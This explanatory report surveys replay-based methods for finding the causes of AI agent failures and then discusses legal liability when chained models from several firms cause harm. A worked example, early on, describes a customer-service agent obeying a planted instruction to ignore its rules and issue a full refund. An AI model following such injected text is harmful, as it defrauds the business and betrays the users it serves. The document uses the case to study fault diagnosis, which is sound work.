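The researchers held the earlier part of a run fixed by feeding the agents the recorded model outputs and tool results up to the suspected fault, then ran everything after it live. The same failure recurred 81% of the time. Most of these replays held only two or three steps fixed. When they held nine or more fixed, the failure recurred about 26 percentage points more often than in a full rerun.

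A single intervention at a suspicious step repaired 20.2% of the failures. Three full reruns repaired 6.9%, and one intervention at a random step repaired 3.7%. Choosing the right step seems to matter, but the agents also got specific advice at the suspicious steps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the step from the effect of the advice.

### Drawing one decision again

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), published in June, measures this randomness and uses it to look for the cause. In its basic test, nobody corrects anything:

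1. Restore exactly what the agent had in front of it before a given step, including its instructions, its tools and the messages so far.
2. Let the same model make that decision again.
3. Let the run continue to the end, with the agent making all later decisions afresh.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the share of bad outcomes with the original run, including a margin of error.

Shah's example is a customer-service agent that reads a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call only carried out a decision the agent had already made, though somebody reading the log might blame the call.

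Suppose the agent falls for the planted instruction 40% of the time, and always carries out a refund once it has decided on one.

| Decision drawn again | Bad outcomes afterwards | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40% | 60 points |
| Decide to refund | 40% | 60 points |
| Call the refund tool | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

An agent restarted at the order lookup also has to decide about the refund again, so the harmless lookup appears to matter as much as the refund decision. Shah therefore ignores the size of the effect and picks the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero. In the example, this step is the decision to refund, which is the last point at which the run could still be rescued.

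The rule needs enough continuations to work. If each continuation from a late step has only a 5% chance of avoiding the harm, there is a 36% chance that 20 continuations will all end badly, and the rule would then pick an earlier step.

Shah's rule can also select a different step from the Who&When definition. In the wrong-price example, if the checker at step 9 sometimes catches the error on a second try, Shah's rule selects step 9, while the Who&When definition selects the copying mistake at step 4.

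Resampling a decision can reveal a mistake only if the agent doesn't make it every time. If the agent always fell for the planted instruction, no step would show any effect, and the engineer would have to change something. Shah's software also lets an engineer force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the message history or switch to another model. In the refund case, deleting the planted instruction and continuing the run would show whether the instruction was the cause.

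### Two steps that fail only together

Testing one step at a time works less well when a failure requires two mistakes. Shah simulated a run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published total for this simulation implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. The run always fails if both original mistakes are kept. Redrawing one step lowers the failure rate to 30%, and redrawing both lowers it to 9%, so the two mistakes together account for 91 percentage points.

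The blame each step gets depends on whether the other step is also drawn again. If the other mistake is left in place, drawing a step again lowers the chance of a bad outcome from 100% to 30%, so the two steps get 70 points each, or 140 together, far more than the total. If the other step is drawn again as well, the chance falls only from 30% to 9%, so they get 21 points each, or 42 together. If the steps hardly ever went wrong when drawn again, the first method would give each of them nearly all the blame and the second would give them almost none.

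The Shapley value averages the two cases:

(0.70 + 0.21)/2 = 0.455.

Shah's software used sampling to estimate values of 0.44 and 0.45 for two steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant step. An engineer still needs the separate results to decide what to repair, as with the sixty suspensions.

Simulations with known answers are a sensible way to check this method, because nobody knows the true shares for a real failure. But Shah reports only two such checks, both on very small runs, so the method's accuracy on long runs of real agents is unknown.

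### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

In October, *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used replay to test models that diagnose failures. The failed runs come from a simulated online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders, send e-mails and adjust stock. A program checks whether each run leaves the shop's records exactly as they should be.

The diagnosing model reads the whole failed run. It knows that the run failed but not why, and it must name one step and one replacement action. The software restores the shop to its state before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent continue five times. It also runs a control, in which the agent's original action takes place at the same step and the agent again continues five times. The score is

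share of successes after the new action − share of successes in the control.

In one run, a customer asked for compensation for late deliveries. The agent issued the refunds, but its e-mail to the customer lacked required content. Thirteen models diagnosed this failure.

| Models | Replacement action | Successes | Successes in control | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Send a better e-mail (step 43) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
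| 2 | Send a better e-mail (step 43) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| 2 | Look up an order (step 34) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 1 | Look up a different order (step 34) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| 1 | Change the amount of a refund (step 42) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The last row shows why the control has to start from the same step. When the agent restarted at step 42 with its original refund, it wrote the e-mail again and succeeded in three of five runs. The model that changed the refund had replaced a correct amount with a wrong one.

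Canale and Soulis used 62 failures that the agents tended to repeat. Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63), and the lowest-scoring model raised it by 32.3. After a correction for the 78 pairwise comparisons, none of the differences between models was statistically significant, so the results don't give a reliable ranking. Every model failed to repair the same five cases, perhaps because some runs contained several independent mistakes that one action couldn't fix.

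As a control, the researchers restarted runs at a random step with the agent's own action, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, compared with 55.8% after Grok's corrections. Without a control, a diagnosis that changed nothing would have earned about half as much credit as the best diagnosis.

Replay also defeats the shortcut of always naming the last step, which Naagarajan and Streif found scored very well on some sets of labeled failures. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol choose the last step every time but left it free to choose the action, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1.

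### A repair is not always the cause

Canale and Soulis say their score measures whether a repair works, not where the failure began. Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 or issue the right refund at step 40 could fix the outcome. Their test counts both repairs as correct, but only the first addresses the original cause.

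A model can repair a failed run by doing the agent's work itself. The nine models that sent a better e-mail did this, but their answers don't explain why the agent wrote a bad one. The better e-mail is enough for a shop that only wants to help this customer, but an engineer needs that explanation to prevent the next failure.

A second test measured how well models could prevent failures rather than explain them afterwards. A supervising model monitored runs in progress and could replace one action just before it took effect, without information on whether the run would fail. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points when it diagnosed them afterwards but only 30.6 when it supervised the runs. It often intervened early by making the agent read a document or look up an order, but the agent could still go on to make the same mistake. The three other models that took both tests showed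 no significant gap.

The failures came from small, inexpensive models, and 41 of the 62 came from one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When the researchers tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, 210 attempts produced only three that it tended to repeat. In the controls, it succeeded in 60% to 80% of the continuations of those three. They were useless for the test because a single replacement action can't raise the success rate much if the agent would usually have succeeded on a second try. As agents improve, more of their failures may be one-off accidents.

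### Saved states that look identical

All of this assumes that the restored run is the same as the original. In November, Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), using 24 situations from a simulated tool environment. They replaced the language model with a fixed script so that the model's randomness couldn't affect the result. Tool calls failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time, and the script retried after each failure.

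The researchers saved each situation, restored it and compared the continuation with the live run. The restored files were byte-for-byte identical to the saved ones, but the continuation differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 situations at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one.

The program's random numbers caused the mismatch. A computer normally takes random numbers from a fixed sequence, which is determined by a starting number called a seed. The live run had used part of its sequence before it was saved. The restored copy had the right seed but started from the wrong position in the sequence, so different tool calls failed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, all 24 continuations matched the live run at both failure rates.

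Comparing restored copies with each other would not have exposed the fault, because all five copies of each situation started from the same wrong position and always agreed. Checking the final result would not have exposed it either, because the script kept trying until it succeeded and the grade never changed. The experiment therefore can't show how often such differences would change the outcome for a real agent, which might give up or choose another tool after a failed call.

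Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard for anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history:

- Restore a working copy of the run, change only the part of the history that the claim is about, and let the agent continue. The change might repair an earlier error, insert one, attribute the same words to a different source, or replace real history with harmless text of the same length.
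- Also restore the run without any change, and report how often it matches the original.

A match can mean that every action is the same or, for an agent that behaves randomly, that outcomes occur with the same frequencies over many continuations. They found no such measurement reported for any earlier method, including those of Ma and colleagues and Shah. Canale and Soulis come close, because their simulated shop has no randomness of its own and their software checks that every recorded action produces exactly the same result as before.

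### Which differences matter

Later in November, *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) examined 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with their own databases. The agent had acted by writing code, so Liu and Lu could re-run the recorded code without calling a model. They did this once with the original settings, as far as they could reconstruct them, and once with the random-number generator reset before every step.

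| What had to match the original run | Original settings | Generator reset at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test result | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test result | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test result only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The two methods differ by 26 runs on the strictest check, but by only four when the printed output doesn't have to match. Most of the mismatches were in the printed expiry times of login tokens. An engineer who used the strictest check would throw away many runs whose databases were correct. But a live agent reads the printed output and might react to a difference, so ignoring the output isn't always safe.

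Runs that pass every check can still differ in ways that matter later. In one run, both methods reproduced the printed output, the databases and the test result. But the agent had logged in 20 times, and resetting the generator at every step produced the same token for each login, while the original settings produced 20 different tokens. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out of the current session and used the first token to edit a playlist. The edit worked with the original settings but failed with the generator reset, because logging out had canceled the only token.

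An engineer testing a repair that involved logging out could therefore get opposite results from two copies that had both passed inspection. Liu and Lu did not test repairs, so they can't say how often this happens.

### Models that vary between runs

Most companies use models that run on a provider's computers, where the same request can produce different answers. Rounding errors depend on which other requests the computer is processing and can change which word the model picks. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to one hosted model with the same seed, none of four comparable answers matched the original, while all 34 matched on computers they controlled. The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model by the time an investigation starts.

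Investigators can work around some of this by running many continuations alongside a simultaneous control and comparing how often each outcome occurs. Bing's advertising platform got this kind of comparison without restoring anything when it randomly varied its minimum scores for ads, because pages with higher and lower minimums had the same mix of users and went through the same software updates. But that experiment measured an average over many pages, while someone investigating a wrongful refund wants to know what caused that particular refund.

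An agent replayed from a restored history has no memory of the original run, which is an advantage over testing people, since Bing couldn't show a user the same page for the first time twice. The people an agent talks to can't be reset this way. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes changing one of a model's replies in a finished conversation and then replaying the user's recorded messages. A real user might have responded differently to the changed reply, just as the assassin reacted to the bodyguard in the poisoning example.

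### Actions with real effects

Replaying a refund or an e-mail on a live system would send it again. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools for this reason, and Canale and Soulis use an imitation shop. Even tools that only read information can behave differently in a replay. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia's servers refused a request they had answered in the original run. Liu and Li's *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) treats replay as the strongest evidence of what a step contributed, but warns that a text log isn't enough to restore hidden state, irreversible operations or changing outside services. A company can build a test copy of its systems with fake payments, but it then has to show that the copy behaves like the original.

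Live experiments on an advertising platform have real effects, but each is usually small, such as showing a user an extra ad. A company could run a similar experiment on its agents if the possible harm is limited, for example by requiring a second check before refunds in a random half of conversations. It could hardly let agents issue wrong refunds at random, although Stripe did something similar when it released payments it believed were fraudulent.

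### The cost of repeated runs

Replay can also require a lot of computing. Testing 13 diagnoses for each of 62 failures, with ten continuations per diagnosis, takes about 8,000 continuations. Canale and Soulis used small agents partly for this reason, and say that a leading model would have needed ten to a hundred times as much computing for each test. Shah's method has to test many steps, and 20 continuations from each step of a 60-step run would take about as much computing as 610 complete runs. Agents also resend much of their history to the model at every step, which Liu and Li identify as a large part of the cost.

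*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) proposes a test that needs less computing because it compares only the agent's next decision with and without a change to what the agent reads. This can show that the change affects the decision, but not that it would have made the run succeed. Engineers can also have a model read the log first and flag the few steps that may be at fault, then replay only those. If the model flags the wrong steps, the replay wastes some computing but will often reveal the mistake.

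A live experiment needs little extra computing because the platform serves its pages anyway, but it needs traffic and time. Suppose a fault causes a wrongful refund in one of every 10,000 conversations, and engineers want to know whether a change halves that rate. A live experiment would need about 470,000 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With replay, the engineers can start from a single recorded failure, provided they can restore it.

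## Legal responsibility across firms, 2011–2026

When the models in a chain belong to different companies, often no company can restore and replay a failed run, because each has only its own model and records. A person harmed by the chain may have good evidence that something went wrong but cannot prove which part was at fault. Lawmakers have mostly responded by deciding who must pay, keep records or check the models, even if nobody finds the exact cause.

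### Many hands

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands". She was writing about ordinary software. Nobody at a software company makes all the decisions, separate teams write separate modules, and these depend on other companies' programs and on hardware that may be faulty. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and others, applied the idea to machine learning.

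Machine learning involves more people. One group defines the task and chooses the data, another trains the model, and a third monitors it. Many developers also start with another company's general-purpose model, which is itself the work of many people. If that model causes harm in a specialized use, the company may have failed to explain its limits, or the developer may have ignored them.

Cooper and colleagues consider tracing such harms a solvable technical challenge. They also point out that whoever has to answer for a harm need not have caused it. People may hold a company accountable because it can afford to pay or is best able to explain what happened.

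Cobbe, Veale and Singh extended the discussion to supply chains in 2023. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites their point that responsibility for a modular AI system falls on many organizations, and adds that researchers have documented few of the relationships between these firms. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why the company at the end of the chain may not learn of a risk. A supplier may keep the risk confidential or be unaware of it, or the risk may arise only when the suppliers' technologies interact, in which case it would not be revealed even if every supplier were completely honest.

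### What bank supervisors ask for

Banks were using chains of models long before language-model agents existed. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It told banks to consider the risk from all their models together, including from "interaction and dependencies among models". When testing a model, banks were also supposed to evaluate how the model's results affected other models that used them as inputs, which would have caught the halved bid in the click-rate example.

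The guidance also recommended that banks keep an inventory listing each model's inputs, outputs and underlying components, including other models. A bank that bought a model had to check it by the same principles as its own models. If the vendor kept the code secret, the bank could vary the inputs and compare the outputs with those of other models. The bank was also supposed to ask the vendor for test results and a clear account of the model's limitations.

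The agencies replaced this guidance on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the point about dependencies and still covers vendors' models. But it drops the instruction to test a model's effect on the models that use its output, and the suggestion that the inventory list component models. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

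The new guidance also excludes generative AI, agentic AI, and simple rule-based software. Suppose a bank's fraud model scores a payment, a fixed rule holds any payment that scores above 0.9, and a language-model agent decides whether to close the customer's account. Only the fraud model clearly falls under the guidance. The bank has to work out its own controls for the other two, and the guidance gives no specific advice on how the three might interact. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

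### Blaming the software in California

Supervisory guidance can make a failure less likely, but a customer harmed by one still has to work out whom to sue. Nissenbaum warned that companies might escape blame by blaming the computer, which she compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) rules out one version of this argument. It became law in October 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026.

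The California law applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm. The defendant can't use the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026), but can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or present evidence that another company was at fault.

The law therefore does little to settle disputes between suppliers. If an agent wrongly deletes a customer's files after reading another company's report, the agent's developer can't argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that the report was wrong and the other company should pay. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill's supporters included the California Federation of Labor Unions, and its opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry group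 TechNet.

One recent American lawsuit did involve a company accused of supplying a component. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had used Character's chatbot heavily, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including the claim that Google was liable as a component maker. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided how much either had contributed to the death.

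### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It counts software as a product, including software that runs on a supplier's own servers. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.

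The new rules cover products that first go on sale or into use after December 8, 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, continues to apply to older products. But a directive takes effect between private parties through national law, and many countries were behind. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that three of the 27 member states, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, had finished putting the directive into national law. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress.

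The directive wouldn't help the sixty suspended sellers. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. According to the European Union's recitals to the directive (2024), which explain its purpose, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't create liability on their own. So the directive leaves most harms from advertising and ranking systems, such as lost sales and skewed job ads, to other laws.

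### An invented example: sixty flooded homes

A chain with the same structure can cause damage that the directive does cover. In this invented case, company D sells a heating controller that contains three models from other companies:

- Company A's model scores each boiler for the risk of a fault.
- Company B's model sets the heating level and turns down boilers that have a high score.
- Company C's agent reads the score and the recent room temperature, and can shut the boiler off.

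During a cold week, model A gives some healthy boilers high fault scores. Model B turns them down, and the rooms get colder. Agent C treats the high scores and cold rooms as two signs of boiler failure, although both result from A's mistake, and shuts the boilers off. Pipes freeze and burst in 60 homes, causing €10,000 of damage in each.

The homeowners' simplest option is to sue D. A manufacturer is liable for a defect in any component that it built into the product or allowed someone else to add, so the homeowners don't have to show which of the three models failed. They can also sue A, B or C, but then they have to show that the company's model was defective and made the controller defective.

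| Company | Why it might have to pay | What it might argue |
|---|---|---|
| D | It sold a controller that shut off working boilers in freezing weather | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time |
| A | Its model scored healthy boilers as faulty | The model was as accurate as anyone could expect |
| B | Its model turned down the heat in freezing weather | D's design required it to turn down risky boilers |
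| C | Its agent shut boilers off on weak evidence | The evidence would have convinced any reasonable system |

B has the best defense, because a component maker isn't liable if the defect comes from the design of the whole product or from the product maker's instructions. Under the directive, a third party's contribution doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability, so C can't reduce what it owes a homeowner by showing that A also made a mistake. The homeowner's own negligence, such as failing to install a safety update, can reduce that amount.

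D's argument about the limits of knowledge looks weak because researchers have written about harmful interactions between models since at least 2014. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what D's own engineers knew. Countries can also abolish this defense. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

D also can't avoid liability by showing that the controller was safe when D sold it, if the defect came from a later software update under D's control. D would still be selling an unsafe controller even if the update improved A's model but made C overreact, like the corrected click rate that halved a bid.

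If D is based outside the EU, the homeowners can also sue its importer or its authorized representative. If they can't identify any responsible company in the EU, they can ask the shop that sold the controller. The shop becomes liable itself unless it names one, or names its own supplier, within a month. None of these companies can use its terms of service to exclude liability to the homeowners, a practice Nissenbaum also criticized in 1996.

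### What the companies must disclose

A homeowner who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make a defendant disclose relevant evidence. In the heating case, this could include the fault scores, the temperature readings, the commands sent to the boiler and the dates of model updates. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may attend a hearing. It can also require a company to present the evidence in an understandable form.

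These rules cover only evidence that a defendant has. If the homeowner sues only D, the directive doesn't require A to hand over its training data or test results, because it leaves evidence from third parties to national law. This gives homeowners a reason to sue the suppliers too. Methods that let firms explain a joint decision without sharing their models might help, but they only show how much the decision relied on a score and can't show whether the score was wrong.

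If the evidence is still inadequate, several presumptions help the homeowner:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- Once the homeowner has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage of a kind typical of that defect.
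- If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the homeowner needs to show only that the defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The defendant can try to rebut any of these. Shutting off a working boiler in freezing weather might well count as an obvious malfunction, and frozen pipes are a typical result of losing heat. The case against D could therefore succeed without anyone explaining how the three models interacted.

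The case against a supplier is harder. Suppose the evidence shows that one of the three models was defective, but each is equally likely to be the one. A court probably wouldn't consider a one-in-three chance enough to call a defect in any particular model likely, so A, B and C might all avoid liability. D would still have to pay, because the controller was defective whichever model was at fault.

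The recitals also say that a court should presume a product defective if it lacks the means to log its operation as the law requires. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit scoring, to log events automatically. A company that supplies a component for such a system must usually agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will give. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days.

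The AI Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the starting date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, including those on logs and component suppliers, until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws regulate. The August 2028 date might apply to the heating controller if its AI were a safety component of a gas boiler. A missing log would create a presumption of defect only if the duty to keep it already applied to that product.

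### How the companies divide the bill

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable. Each homeowner can collect the full €10,000 from any one of them, but no more than €10,000 in total. The company that pays can then seek money from the others, under rules the directive leaves to national law.

Suppose D pays all 60 homeowners a total of €600,000 and then seeks to recover the money from its suppliers. Suppose also that fixing each model would have had the same effect as in the seller example, so a working version of A would have saved 55 homes. A court could use Shapley values, though the directive doesn't require it to.

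| Models the court finds defective | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | €242,000 | €142,000 | €217,000 |
| A and C only | €325,000 | €0 | €275,000 |

In the second row, the formula leaves model B unchanged and divides the damage between the other two fixes. A would therefore save about €83,000 if the court found B defective too, even though A's own mistake would be the same. A would want to blame B, and B would want to blame D's design. If C has gone bankrupt, D may be unable to recover any of C's share.

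Under the directive, D can agree in its contract not to recover money from A if A is a software company that qualifies as a small enterprise in EU law (fewer than 50 employees and limited revenue or assets). The recitals justify this as support for innovation, since D is liable to the homeowners anyway.

The protection is incomplete. The homeowners can still sue A directly for the full €600,000, which they might do if D went bankrupt. The rule also mentions only the manufacturer that builds the software into its product, so A's agreement with D wouldn't necessarily stop C from seeking a contribution. And A gets the protection only if D agrees to it, while a large manufacturer might instead insist on a contract that makes A cover all its losses.

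### Is joint liability fair?

The main argument for joint liability is that the homeowners had no say in how the companies divided the work. They don't know how the models interact, while D chose the suppliers and could have tested the whole chain. If each company owed only its own share, the homeowners would have to prove every share separately. They would lose C's share if C went bankrupt, and they might get nothing from A, B or C if nobody could prove which model was at fault.

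A supplier that earns €2 on each controller could face a claim for €10,000 per flooded home, even if other companies caused most of the damage. It may have to insure against the whole loss, raise its prices or stop supplying such products. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, which is mainly about the responsibilities of regulated users of AI, argues that making one member of a supply chain responsible for the whole makes no legal sense. It proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm.

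The four criteria can point to different companies. In the heating case, A contributed the original error, C took the final action, and D had the most control over how the models worked together. A court would have to decide how much each criterion counts, and the homeowners might wait years for their money. Joint liability lets the homeowners collect compensation before the companies argue over how to divide the bill. The criteria could still guide that division.

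Another objection is that companies may stop looking for the fault once somebody has paid. If it would cost €100,000 to find out whether model B was defective, and the answer is worth at most €83,000 to A, then A has no financial reason to investigate. D and its suppliers might agree in advance to split every loss by fixed percentages. This would be cheap and predictable, but nobody would learn why the boilers shut off.

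Making each company pay only its own share wouldn't necessarily solve this. No single homeowner would spend €100,000 to recover €10,000, and even a group of 60 would have to raise the money before knowing whether it could win. D also still has a reason to investigate under joint liability, because the same fault could flood more homes next winter. That reason is weaker if D plans to stop selling the controller or can replace all three models without finding out which one failed.

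Separating the search for causes from compensation protects it better, as the NTSB does when it investigates crashes without deciding who should pay. Duties to keep logs and report serious incidents also help, because they apply regardless of what the companies have agreed about money. The US settlement over Meta's housing ads instead required a measurable result, without identifying the model that had caused the skew. A regulator could similarly require D to show that its controllers no longer shut off working boilers in freezing weather, and leave D to decide which model to change.
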